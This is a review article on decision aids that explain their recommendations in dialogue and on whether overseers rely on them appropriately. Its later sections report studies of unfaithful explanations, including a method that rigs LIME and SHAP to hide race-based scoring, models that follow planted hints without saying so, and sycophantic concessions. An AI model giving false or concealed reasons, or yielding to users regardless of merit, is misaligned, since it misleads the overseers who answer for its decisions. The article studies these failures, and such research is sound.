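# Decision-support systems that explain themselves in dialogue: do they make human overseers more accountable or more complacent?

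## What are these systems, and what would count as accountable oversight?

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends a decision for which a person remains responsible, such as a diagnosis, the approval of a loan, or the order in which patients receive a scarce treatment. Some decision aids answer questions about their recommendations. The person can ask why the system recommends refusing a loan, or what would have to change for it to recommend approval, and then ask follow-up questions. Such an exchange over several turns is an explanatory dialogue. Researchers have built systems for these dialogues since the 1970s, at first with hand-written rules and lately with large language models. The overseer is the person who can accept, change or reject the recommendation and has to answer for the result.

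One of the earliest examples comes from MYCIN, a program built at Stanford to advise physicians on diagnosing and treating infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues and first published in 1977, reproduces a session in which the program has already asked a physician fourteen questions about an unidentified organism. The fifteenth is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is applying: the organism is a gram-negative rod that grows with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", weighted at 0.8, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY brings up the next rule in the chain, which uses that category to identify the organism. The physician then uses the command HOW to ask how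 the program reached its earlier conclusions. MYCIN cites another rule for the organism's tolerance of oxygen, and for the gram stain it prints "You said so", with a reference to question 11.

The physician can see from that last reply that the conclusion rests partly on a fact she typed in herself, and she can check whether she typed it correctly.

### Who questions whom

In the MYCIN session the person questions the system, and most later work follows that pattern. A recent example is the loan assistant that He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju built for *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025). A participant reads an applicant's profile of eleven features, sees the system's prediction, and can then ask which features mattered most, what the smallest change to the profile that would reverse the prediction is, or what the system would predict for a different income. One version offers these questions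 as buttons, and another runs on GPT-4 and lets the participant type anything.

The system can also examine the person's judgement, rather than only collect data as MYCIN did with its fifteen questions. At Stanford in the early 1980s, Curt Langlotz adapted ONCOCIN, a cancer-treatment adviser, to compare a physician's proposed treatment plan with its own and explain where the two disagreed. In a modern relative built by He and colleagues, participants name the three features that drove their first decision. The assistant then steers the conversation towards those features and reports how they figure in the system's own reasoning. Both are closer to a critique than to a cross-examination, because neither makes the person defend an answer.

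In a third arrangement, simulated experts discuss the case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that add little, and one checks the others for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, the same model settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered a toxin in the first round, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

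A doctor who read such a debate would see an objection raised and answered, which a bare recommendation does not offer. But one model produces all five voices, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five colleagues. The study by Nori and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy on 304 hard published cases. The panel's most accurate configuration scored 85.5% on the full set, while 21 physicians working alone on 56 of the cases, with no access to language models, reached the right diagnosis 19.9% of the time. The study did not test how a staged debate affects someone who must accept or reject its conclusion.

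### From WHY to conversation

MYCIN's WHY command began as a debugging tool, a command Edward Shortliffe had added to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN group recall realizing at their weekly meetings that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Randall Davis turned the command into WHY, added HOW, and had the program keep a tree of its goals so that the user could trace the whole chain of reasoning. In the group's later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system.

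The group acknowledged that MYCIN had "no sense of dialogue". It made no use of earlier exchanges, so the user had to state the subject of every question afresh. They also acknowledged that it lacked the medical knowledge behind its rules. A physician could learn that the program linked an infection acquired outside hospital to the enterobacteriaceae, but not what justified the link.

William Swartout at MIT generalized this second complaint. Explanation programs of the time translated code, or a trace of its execution, into English. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout argued that such a translation can show a user what a program did but not why it was reasonable, because the programmer needs the justifying knowledge only while writing the program and leaves it out of the code. His system XPLAIN recorded the decisions made during the writing of a program that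 advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug, and drew its explanations from that record. An overseer who knows only which rule fired can check that the program applied it properly, but has no grounds for overruling the rule.

Machine-learning models later replaced hand-written rules in many of these roles, and their explanations took a different form, typically a chart of how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 26 people who used such charts at work: 14 doctors who also did research, and 12 policy researchers who studied financial models such as those for loan approval. Twenty-five disliked that they couldn't hold a conversation with the explanation, and 24 disliked that they couldn't tell how accurate it was. Many imagined treating the model as "another colleague" that they could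 hold to account by asking why it had made a decision.

The interviews are good evidence of what these people wanted. But all of them already used explanation tools, and only 11 understood the technical details of even one of the methods they relied on. The interviews can't show whether conversation would have made them better at spotting a bad prediction.

### Two expectations

The hope is that questioning the system exposes errors and leaves a record. A physician who asks HOW can find a wrong input, and further questions can reveal a weak reason. A supervisor or a court could later read the transcript.

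The rival expectation is that fluent answers reassure overseers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists persuasion among the purposes of explanation because physicians, who are morally and legally responsible for acting on advice, must understand it and sometimes be persuaded of it. But persuasion works just as well when the advice is wrong. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier experiments found that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible-sounding ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

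A credit dialogue in *Enhancing Model Transparency* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how this might happen. The system predicts that an applicant would get a loan and names the amount requested as the most influential factor. The user asks why a high amount improves the chances. The system answers that larger loans may pose higher risks for lenders and so call for a stricter look at the borrower's finances. It took this answer from arguments that ChatGPT had drafted and the researchers had checked by hand for accuracy. The answer is sound as a statement about lending, but it suggests that a high amount would lower the applicant's chances, when the user had asked why it improves them. A busy reader could easily miss this and accept the explanation.

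Some evidence supports both expectations. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four language models descriptions of business data in which two things were correlated but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. The models' answers included this caveat in 91.7% to 100% of trials when the prompt framed the task as academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for practical advice. A single follow-up, asking the model to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", restored the caveat in 71.4% to 100% of the cases. But this question refers directly to causation, so an overseer who thinks to ask it has already partly identified the problem, while one who doesn't is left with confident advice that lacks the caveat.

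### Accountability, complacency and overreliance

Practitioners who want to hold a model accountable like a colleague are using the word loosely. This subject needs the narrower definition in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend his or her conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face good or bad consequences as a result. A loan officer is in such a relationship if she must defend a refusal before her bank's credit committee and could lose her lending authority. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because they distinguish being held to account from merely providing information. Openness is not enough either, because it does not guarantee that any forum will scrutinise what it can see.

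On this definition, the accountable party is the overseer and never the decision aid, which can answer questions but bears no consequences. An explanatory dialogue can help or hinder her in accounting for her conduct. It helps if it gives her reasons that she has tested and can defend as her own. If she can tell the committee only that the system gave a convincing answer, she has not explained her own conduct. A stored transcript that nobody examines may add transparency, but it does not add accountability. This definition does not settle what the law requires of overseers.

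Overseers' automation bias and complacency also need to be distinguished. Automation bias is the tendency to adopt an automated recommendation, or to miss what the system did not flag, without checking independently. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. This is a reason to doubt that dialogue will cure complacency, since conversation takes time and the people most at risk have the least time to spare.

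Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation, whereas complacency means checking too little, so either can occur without the other. A loan officer who accepts fifty sound recommendations without reading them is complacent but has not yet overrelied on the system. If a colleague questions the system for ten minutes about a bad recommendation and then accepts it, that is overreliance without complacency. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong.

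### Measuring reliance

Many studies ask participants how far they trusted a system or how satisfied they were with it. These ratings measure none of the things just defined, because they do not record whether anyone checked and they involve no forum. They are also a poor guide to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Even ratings that matched behaviour perfectly would not be enough, because whether it is good to follow advice depends on whether the advice is right.

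Feustel and colleagues gave half of their 32 participants a model trained on inverted data, so that it learned the wrong answers. Participants rated its decisions as more plausible in the dialogues where they had asked for background knowledge, 3.40 against 2.44 on a five-point scale. The higher figure came from only five ratings, and the difference was not statistically significant. Still, the researchers suspected that their questionnaire had measured how the whole system appeared rather than the quality of its predictions.

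He and colleagues therefore measured trust with questionnaires and reliance separately, with two behavioural measures. Each participant first decided on a loan alone, then saw the system's prediction and its explanation, and then decided again. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the participant switched to the system's answer, counting only cases where the participant was wrong at first and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the participant kept their original answer, counting only cases where that answer was right and the system was wrong.

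Suppose an overseer decides ten loan cases. In four, her first judgement is wrong and the aid is right. She switches to the aid's answer in three of these, so her relative AI reliance is 0.75. In two others, her first judgement is right and the aid is wrong. She keeps her answer in one of these, so her relative self-reliance is 0.5. In the remaining four, she and the aid agree from the start, and she changes none of her decisions. They are both right in three of these and both wrong in one. The table compares her with three other people who make the same first judgements on the same ten cases.

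| Overseer | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final decisions that match the aid | Final decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer in the example | 0.75 | 0.5 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Always follows the aid | 1 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Never changes her mind | 0 | 1 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Switches only when the aid is right | 1 | 1 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

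The two reliance measures distinguish all four people, but accuracy or the rate of agreement alone does not. The overseer in the example has the same accuracy as someone who accepts everything, since both get seven right. She also has the same rate of agreement as the ideal overseer, since both end up agreeing with the aid eight times.

The two measures also have to be kept separate, because an explanation can move them in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that listed features. They lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. Both ranges extend nearly to zero, so the size of either effect is very uncertain. But an average of the two measures could have shown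 no change while people became worse at resisting bad advice.

The measures have limits that matter for oversight. They require someone to know the right answer, which is possible with old loan data but often impossible on the day of a decision. They also require the overseer to commit to a judgement before seeing the advice, which many workplaces do not ask for. The self-reliance figure in the example is based on only two cases, so a single decision would change it by 0.5. Neither measure counts the case in which the overseer and the aid were both wrong from the start, although that may be where she had the least reason to question the system and where questioning it would have done the most good.

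## How does the system turn a question into an explanation?

Decision aids that predict or classify usually have separate components for prediction and conversation. The predictive model takes in an applicant's details and produces a score, but it cannot answer questions about the score. A conversational layer does this by interpreting each question, running a suitable calculation on the predictive model, and putting the result into words. A mistake at any of these steps can give the overseer a fluent but wrong answer.

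Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 1 and recommends approval at 0.50 or above. The average past applicant also scores 0.50. A new applicant has a good income and a poor credit history, and wants to borrow $20,000. Compared with the average, her income adds 0.10 to her score, her credit history subtracts 0.25 and the size of the loan subtracts 0.05. Her score is therefore 0.30, and the model recommends refusal. The loan officer who has to sign the decision can ask several questions about it, and each needs a different calculation.

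### What each method computes

Systems usually answer "Why?" with a feature attribution, which divides a score among the features that produced it. Many use SHAP, a method whose contributions add up to the difference between this applicant's score and the average. Her contributions are +0.10, −0.25 and −0.05, which sum to −0.20. The system can answer that her credit history, at −0.25, counted most against her.

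The bank's model adds its features together, so each feature's contribution is easy to find. When features interact, SHAP has to divide their joint effect between them. For example, another model might give everyone with a poor credit history a score of 0.30, and people with a good history 0.90 if their income is high and 0.50 if it is low. If the four groups are equally common, the average is again 0.50. An applicant with a high income and a poor history scores 0.30. Learning her income first raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.60, and learning her history then lowers it by 0.30. In the opposite order, her history lowers it by 0.20 and her income changes nothing. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives income +0.05 and credit history −0.25.

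Let v(S) be the expected score once the features in the set S are known. The contribution of feature i is the average of v(S with i added) − v(S) over every possible order of the features, where S is the set of features that come before i. The number of orders grows so fast with the number of features that programs usually estimate this average.

In the second model, SHAP gives the applicant's income a positive contribution, but a pay rise would not raise her score because everyone with a poor history scores 0.30. An attribution explains the present score and does not predict the effect of changing a feature.

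A user who asks "What would change it?" needs a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have to differ in a case for the recommendation to change. This kind of explanation also suits contrastive questions, such as "why refusal rather than approval?" The program searches for an altered version of the applicant that scores at least 0.50 and differs as little as possible from the real one. Suppose a good credit history would contribute +0.15 instead of −0.25. Changing that one feature would raise the score of the bank's applicant to 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.70, and the model would recommend approval.

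To answer "What if the loan were smaller?", the system changes the loan amount and runs the model again, but someone has to specify the new amount. Suppose the officer chooses $10,000, which contributes +0.03. The new score is 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.38, so the system still recommends refusal. If the amount were left vague, the system could truthfully reply that a smaller loan would improve the applicant's score, and the officer might take that to mean it would change the recommendation.

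The result of a counterfactual search depends on the designer's choices. The applicant could reach exactly 0.50 by halving the loan and earning enough to gain another 0.12. Whether that is a smaller change than a good credit history depends on how the designer measures distance. Designers also decide which changes to allow. For a heart-disease model, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, restricted the search to values within the range of the training data, so that it would suggest only plausible patients. A plausible change may still be one that the person cannot make, such as repairing her credit history by next week.

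A partial dependence plot is the usual tool for answering "how does loan size affect scores in general?" The program gives every past applicant the same loan size, averages the resulting scores, and repeats this for other sizes. In the bank's model, the average would be 0.45 at $20,000 and 0.53 at $10,000. The average can mislead, since a feature that raises scores for half the applicants and lowers them for the other half may produce a flat line. Varying the loan size for this applicant alone gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which would run through 0.30 at $20,000 and 0.38 at $10,000.

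A decision path answers the question "which steps led to this?" It comes from a decision tree, a model that applies a fixed series of tests to each case, such as whether the credit history is good and then whether income exceeds a set level. The path lists the tests applied to this applicant and their results. The bank's model has no such steps. A designer could train a tree to imitate it, but the path would then show how the tree reached its result rather than how the bank's model did.

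### Questions that an explanation cannot answer

People often infer more from these explanations than the methods support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people without machine-learning training three explanations of a credit-limit decision, one at a time, and asked them the same four questions each time. The table restates those questions for the loan case and shows which explanation contains the answer to each.

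| Question | SHAP | Counterfactual | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features mattered most to this score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did her credit history count for or against her? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a larger loan raise or lower her score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could she change to be approved? | No | Yes | Yes |

Participants read the "yes" cells well, but in the "no" cells they rarely concluded that the answer was missing. Four of the nine used the sign and size of a SHAP contribution to predict the effect of changing the feature, which is the mistake in the pay rise example. Seven assumed that the features named in a counterfactual were the most important, and all nine ranked importance by the shape of the ICE curves. Showing them all three explanations together did not reliably correct these readings. Neither did a chatbot that fetched the right explanation for each question,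 because it never pointed out what was wrong with the earlier inference.

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that compares each question with a stored description of what the explanation on screen can support. If the question goes further, the chatbot tells the user why the explanation can't answer it and supplies a suitable one. They tested it online with 316 people, who later answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot. When the explanation could not answer a question, people who had seen only SHAP charts correctly chose "cannot tell from this explanation" 28.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% for those who had used the chatbot. For ICE curves, the figures were 16.4% and 60.6%. Chatbot users still answered more than a third of these questions as though the explanation could settle them.

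### From the question to the calculation

The simplest way to identify a question is to let the user pick it from a list. In the button version of the loan assistant by He and colleagues, the user chooses among three topics: the current recommendation, the recommendation for a modified profile, and the general influence of one feature. These topics cover five questions, each of which triggers one of the five methods. The user fills in any missing detail using a menu or form. Buttons prevent the program from misinterpreting the question, but a loan officer who doubts that the credit record belongs to the applicant has no button to ask about it.

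Feustel and colleagues trained a small language model to sort typed questions into categories. They also wrote rules that choose a reply based on what the dialogue has already covered, so the same question can get a different kind of answer the second time. The system answers a first request for an explanation with the attributions. It answers later requests with one of the prepared background arguments, or with a counterfactual if none fits.

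*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents TalkToModel, a system that handles a wider range of questions by translating each one into a small formal language. The language's operations include filtering the data, changing a value, predicting and explaining. "What if she borrowed $10,000?" would become an instruction to select this applicant, set the loan size to 10,000 and predict. The system works out who "she" is by looking back to the last selection in the conversation, which MYCIN could not do.

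For each new dataset, TalkToModel fills hand-written patterns with the names of the features, producing 20,000 to 40,000 questions paired with translations into a formal language, and trains a language model on them. It also blocks any translation that breaks the formal language's rules, so the computer can always run the result, even when it doesn't match the user's question. The best version translated 76.8% of test questions about diabetes exactly right, but only 63.5% of those about credit. For credit questions that combined operations in ways absent from the training examples, the figure was 44.6%.

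When someone asks "why?", TalkToModel also has to choose an attribution method. It runs SHAP and several settings of LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one case. It then changes the features that each candidate ranks highest and keeps the candidate whose top features move the prediction most. In the loan case, it would choose a ranking with credit history on top over one with loan size on top if changing the credit history moved the score further. The chosen ranking is only the best of the candidates, and all of them may be poor.

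Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard that offered similar analyses as charts under separate tabs. Forty-five health workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning used each interface to answer five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. The health workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel, and 91.8% of those answers were correct. With the dashboard they answered 74.7%, and 66.1% of those answers were correct. If unanswered questions count as wrong, they got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question across the study was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 with the dashboard. The participants did not have to judge whether a prediction was right, so the study shows that conversation made information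 easier to find, but it did not measure reliance.

More recent systems drop the formal language. A general-purpose language model receives the question, the conversation so far and a written description of each available function, then returns the name of the function to run and its inputs. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives such a model eleven functions, including "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to get a different result". If an input is missing, SimXAI looks for it earlier in the conversation and, if it isn't there, prompts the user for it. For example, if a user types "what if the loan were smaller?", SimXAI should prompt them to say how much smaller.

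To measure what the language model adds, Nguyen and colleagues used it to replace TalkToModel's original parser and reply templates, keeping the data, predictive model and explanation methods the same. With the new version, thirty lay users answered 92.1% of questions about a diabetes model correctly, up from 59.0% with the old one, and needed about half as many turns per correct answer. Since both versions ran the same calculations, the old one did worse because of how it understood questions and presented results. Users of the old version scored far below the health workers in the 2022 study, but the two studies used different participants and questions, and the later one deliberately included questions that needed follow-ups.

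Switching to a language model doesn't guarantee that the system will interpret questions well. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions about a building's energy use. The best chose exactly the right functions and inputs for 93% to 94% of questions, depending on the test set, while the two weakest scored between 74% and 79%. Those lower scores are about what TalkToModel's parser achieved on its easiest dataset, though the test questions differed.

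Research prototypes now commonly use a language model that calls explanation functions. SimXAI, the Explainability Assistant and the chatbot by Xuan and colleagues, all from 2026, work this way, as did the GPT-4 version of the loan assistant by He and colleagues in 2025. He and colleagues also built a version with buttons, so menus are still used, at least for comparison in experiments.

### From the result to the reply

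TalkToModel inserts its results into prepared sentences, so it cannot misquote a number. SimXAI lets the language model write the reply. Nguyen and colleagues compared SimXAI's replies with the output of its functions and found that the output fully supported 93.6% of replies to a set of questions about sentiment analysis and 91.5% of replies to a set about heart rate. A reply that misquoted a score of 0.38 would look no different from an accurate one. SimXAI can also skip the functions and answer from the language model's general knowledge. An officer who asks why credit history matters may then get a sensible paragraph about lending that is not based on the bank's model.

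Barbu and colleagues took the opposite approach in the heart-disease version of the Explainability Assistant. When a user asks what the predictive model predicted for patient 42 and which features contributed most, the language model names two functions to run and writes a sentence saying what it is about to do. The hospital's own server runs the functions and displays the results in fixed templates, without sending them to the language model. This keeps patient records away from the company that operates the language model and prevents the language model from distorting a result, but it also means the language model cannot detect a result that makes no sense.

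The remaining danger is that the system gives a correct result for the wrong patient. When a question did not specify a patient, two of the six language models that Barbu and colleagues tested sometimes picked patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. The display lists the functions and inputs, so an attentive user could notice this.

In their small user study, conversation helped people focus on the individual patient. With the chat interface, four of five participants correctly named the feature that had contributed most to one patient's prediction. With a dashboard that showed single-patient and overall charts side by side, all five instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients. But when the chat task asked what kind of predictive model they were using, one participant described the language model that ran the conversation. People who confuse the two may judge the classifier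 by the chatbot's fluency instead of by the classifier's accuracy, which was 80% on test patients.

### When one model recommends and explains

A language model can also make the recommendation and explain it itself. The officer pastes in the applicant's file, and the model recommends refusal because a poor credit history outweighs a good income. This may be the same answer that SHAP supported, but no calculated baseline of 0.50 or contribution of −0.25 lies behind it, because the model wrote the reason in the same way that it wrote the recommendation. MAI-DxO, the simulated panel of doctors from 2025, has this design. Some systems combine the two approaches. *InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted TalkToModel to models that process language and added free-text reasons as another operation beside the calculated explanations.

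When a separate method produces the explanation, an officer who doubts a reply can have someone rerun the SHAP function and compare its numbers with the text. If the language model supplies the reasons itself, the dialogue contains nothing to compare them with. If the officer asks "what if the loan were $10,000?", the model may only predict its recommendation without assessing the changed application. The officer can still test that prediction by resubmitting the file with only the loan amount changed, preferably several times because the answer may vary between runs. This would show whether the amount affects the recommendation, but not whether the credit history was the reason for the original refusal.

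## Are the reasons it gives the reasons it acted on?

The loan officer who resubmits a file with a smaller loan sees how the system responds. The system's explanation in conversation is only a claim about its behaviour, and may be false. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the recommendation. A faithful reason can still be a bad one. Recommending refusal because of the applicant's surname would be indefensible, but if that were the reason, the officer would need to know it. A sensible explanation about credit history could be unfaithful, because credit history may have had nothing to do with the decision.

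A stated reason can differ from the real one at three points. The method that calculates an explanation may misrepresent the predictive model. A language model may add or drop something when putting the reason into words. The overseer may infer more than the reply contains.

### Explanations that hide a feature

Many explanation methods build a simpler account that reproduces a model's outputs. Such an account can match every output and still name the wrong feature. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone from one district and no one else, and the applicants from that district are exactly the ones who rent their homes. The rule "refuse renters" then fits all the model's decisions, although the model does not use housing status.

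*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proved that such cases exist and tested their effect on people. The researchers asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that did the reverse. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified accounts, each of which matched the model's predictions at least 97% of the time. They then asked the students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

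Only 9.1% of those who saw the actual rules said yes. The share was 70% among those whose account left out race and gender, and 88% among those whose account also cited the two facts the students approved of. All participants had read a warning that the accounts showed correlations rather than causes. Each group had only about ten people, and none had to decide a defendant's case, but the gap is too wide for small group size alone to explain.

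Six other students could use a tool that answered questions about the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. This is encouraging for dialogue, but the group was very small and the tool gave honest answers.

A dishonest supplier could rig a system to give wrong reasons for its decisions. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) shows how to deceive two attribution methods that feed a model many altered copies of a case and measure how its output changes. Many of the copies combine features in ways that no real person does, so an attacker can add a component that recognises the copies and scores them on something harmless, while the model goes on scoring real people by race. The explanation then names the harmless feature. Classifiers that decided only on race or gender looked innocuous under LIME and, less completely, under SHAP.

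In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues modified a trained model so that many feature-importance methods gave misleading results, with little change in the model's accuracy. Researchers were still working on defences years later, for example in *SHLIME* (2025). None of this work shows that a supplier has manipulated a model in this way. But if the company that sells a decision aid also supplies its explanations, those explanations are weak evidence for holding the company to account.

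### What the written reasons leave out

When a language model only reports the results of a calculation, someone can check its reply against those results, as Nguyen and colleagues did for SimXAI. When the model makes the recommendation itself, there are no such results to check against, so researchers test its reasons indirectly by planting a hint that changes its answer and then looking for the hint in its written reasoning.

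Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models followed planted cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, without mentioning them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

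Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If that option was C, for example, one hint stated that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, and another stated that the model had chosen C in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not reliably higher for larger models.

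These percentages depend heavily on how strictly one reads the reasoning. For the professor hint, the main judge, another language model, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint and counted 53.9% of the switches as acknowledged. A second procedure, which began by searching for phrases such as "professor said", counted 97.3%. A model may mention the professor and then write as if it had worked out the answer independently. The wording of the hints also matters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study against 39% in the earlier one, and Young attributes part of the difference to more explicit hints. The safest conclusion is that every model sometimes followed a hint without acknowledging it, and that no single rate can be applied to loan decisions or diagnoses.

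An overseer may also see less than the judges saw. Reasoning models write a long working text before replying to the user, and many products show only the reply. A keyword count found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the working texts but only about 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The prompt asked the models to select an option, which may have encouraged short replies, and some of them might have mentioned the hint if a user had asked why. A loan file can contain the same sort of hint. If a branch manager has written "I'd refuse this one" in the notes, the model could follow the note but cite the credit history as its reason.

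Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with simple hints, which they could copy, and complex hints, which they had to work out. All eleven followed some simple hints without saying so, though how often they did this varied about tenfold between models. All but one rarely did this with complex hints. An overseer is therefore more likely to find a long calculation in the written reasoning than a single remark that changed the decision.

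A model's reasoning can also look conscientious when the model is not doing its assigned task. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to stay faithful to the sources they received. When GPT-4o departed from them, its reasoning typically discussed the structure of the documents and never mentioned the departure. Claude's reasoning read like responsible deliberation, but Claude was assessing safety instead of doing the task. A reader could notice this substitution only by comparing the reasoning with the original instruction, which the user of a commercial decision aid may never see. The study did not test how models report attributions, so it does not show how often a model would soften or omit an awkward SHAP value.

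Anthropic conceded in its 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable evaluation dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning (quoted in Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*).

### What the listener adds

Even a faithful explanation can leave the overseer with a false belief. In interviews by Xuan and colleagues, for example, some people took a feature's SHAP contribution as a forecast of what raising that feature would do. The researchers call such explanations "leaky" because the charts don't show how they were made. Readers need that information to tell which inferences are valid, and without it they make plausible guesses.

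Further explanations sometimes strengthened the guess. One participant ranked the features by the shape of their ICE curves, which show how the score responds when one feature varies. The participant then found a similar ranking in the SHAP chart and took the agreement as proof that the curves could be read that way. Even after the chatbot had supplied the correct ranking, another participant still believed that a counterfactual lists the most important features.

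The researchers' online experiment also included a reduced chatbot, which told users why the explanation on screen could not answer their question but did not give them an explanation that could. The table compares how often people correctly answered "cannot tell from this explanation" with this chatbot and with the full version, Explanation Navigator.

| Help received beforehand | SHAP: recognised that the chart could not answer | ICE: recognised that the chart could not answer |
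|---|---|---|
| A brief note on what the chart shows | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the chart's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that explains the limits and supplies a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Scores rose on the questions that the charts could answer, from 67.6% to 80.4% for SHAP with the full version, which suggests that the chatbots did not merely teach people to answer "cannot tell" more often. The effect of time is harder to rule out, since people with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10. But the two chatbot groups spent nearly the same time, so extra practice does not easily explain the difference between them.

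Over-interpretation was also common when people chose their own questions. By an automated count, 77.5% of the questions they typed to the two chatbots asked for something the displayed chart could not provide. The groups' comprehension differed a great deal, but their ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, had already found that people were overconfident when they misread explanations, and more likely to misread the ones that were easy to comprehend. An overseer's sense that a reply was clear is therefore poor evidence that she understood it.

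### Why an objection is a weak test

An overseer can test a doubtful reason by objecting to it and seeing whether the system stands by it, but a language model's concessions are hard to interpret. Language models tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy, so they may concede even to a bad objection, unlike a colleague who gives way only to good arguments.

Suppose a model recommends refusal in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. The officer objects every time. The model withdraws 18 of its 20 wrong recommendations, but also 48 of the 80 right ones. Only 18 of the 66 withdrawn recommendations were wrong, so a withdrawal raises the chance that the original recommendation was wrong from 20% to just 27%. The officer learns more when the model keeps its recommendation, because 32 of those 34 recommendations were right. If the model withdrew right and wrong recommendations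 equally often, she would learn nothing from its response about which were wrong.

Experiments with suggested answers confirm this tendency and show that it varies greatly between models. Young cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, in which five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users had suggested. In his own data, the sentence about the Stanford professor moved models to the professor's wrong answer in 2,034 of 5,976 trials, or about 34%. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave four models all the evidence they needed to answer 122 questions, together with a suggested answer. Nemotron adopted the suggestion 25 times when the wording was confident and 51 times when it was insistent. Gemma adopted it once under each wording, and the other two models adopted it at most four times under either. An officer who does not know how readily her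 own system gives way cannot tell how much its concession should count as evidence.

All of these suggestions arrived with the question, before the model had answered, so they are only indirect evidence about how it responds to a user who objects afterwards. A model that has already answered may be pulled both towards agreeing with the user and towards staying consistent with its first answer. Young's hint about an earlier conversation is relevant to consistency. It changed about 11% of answers, far fewer than the professor hint, but the main judge found that it was acknowledged in only 35.5% of those cases, the lowest rate among the five hints the judge assessed.

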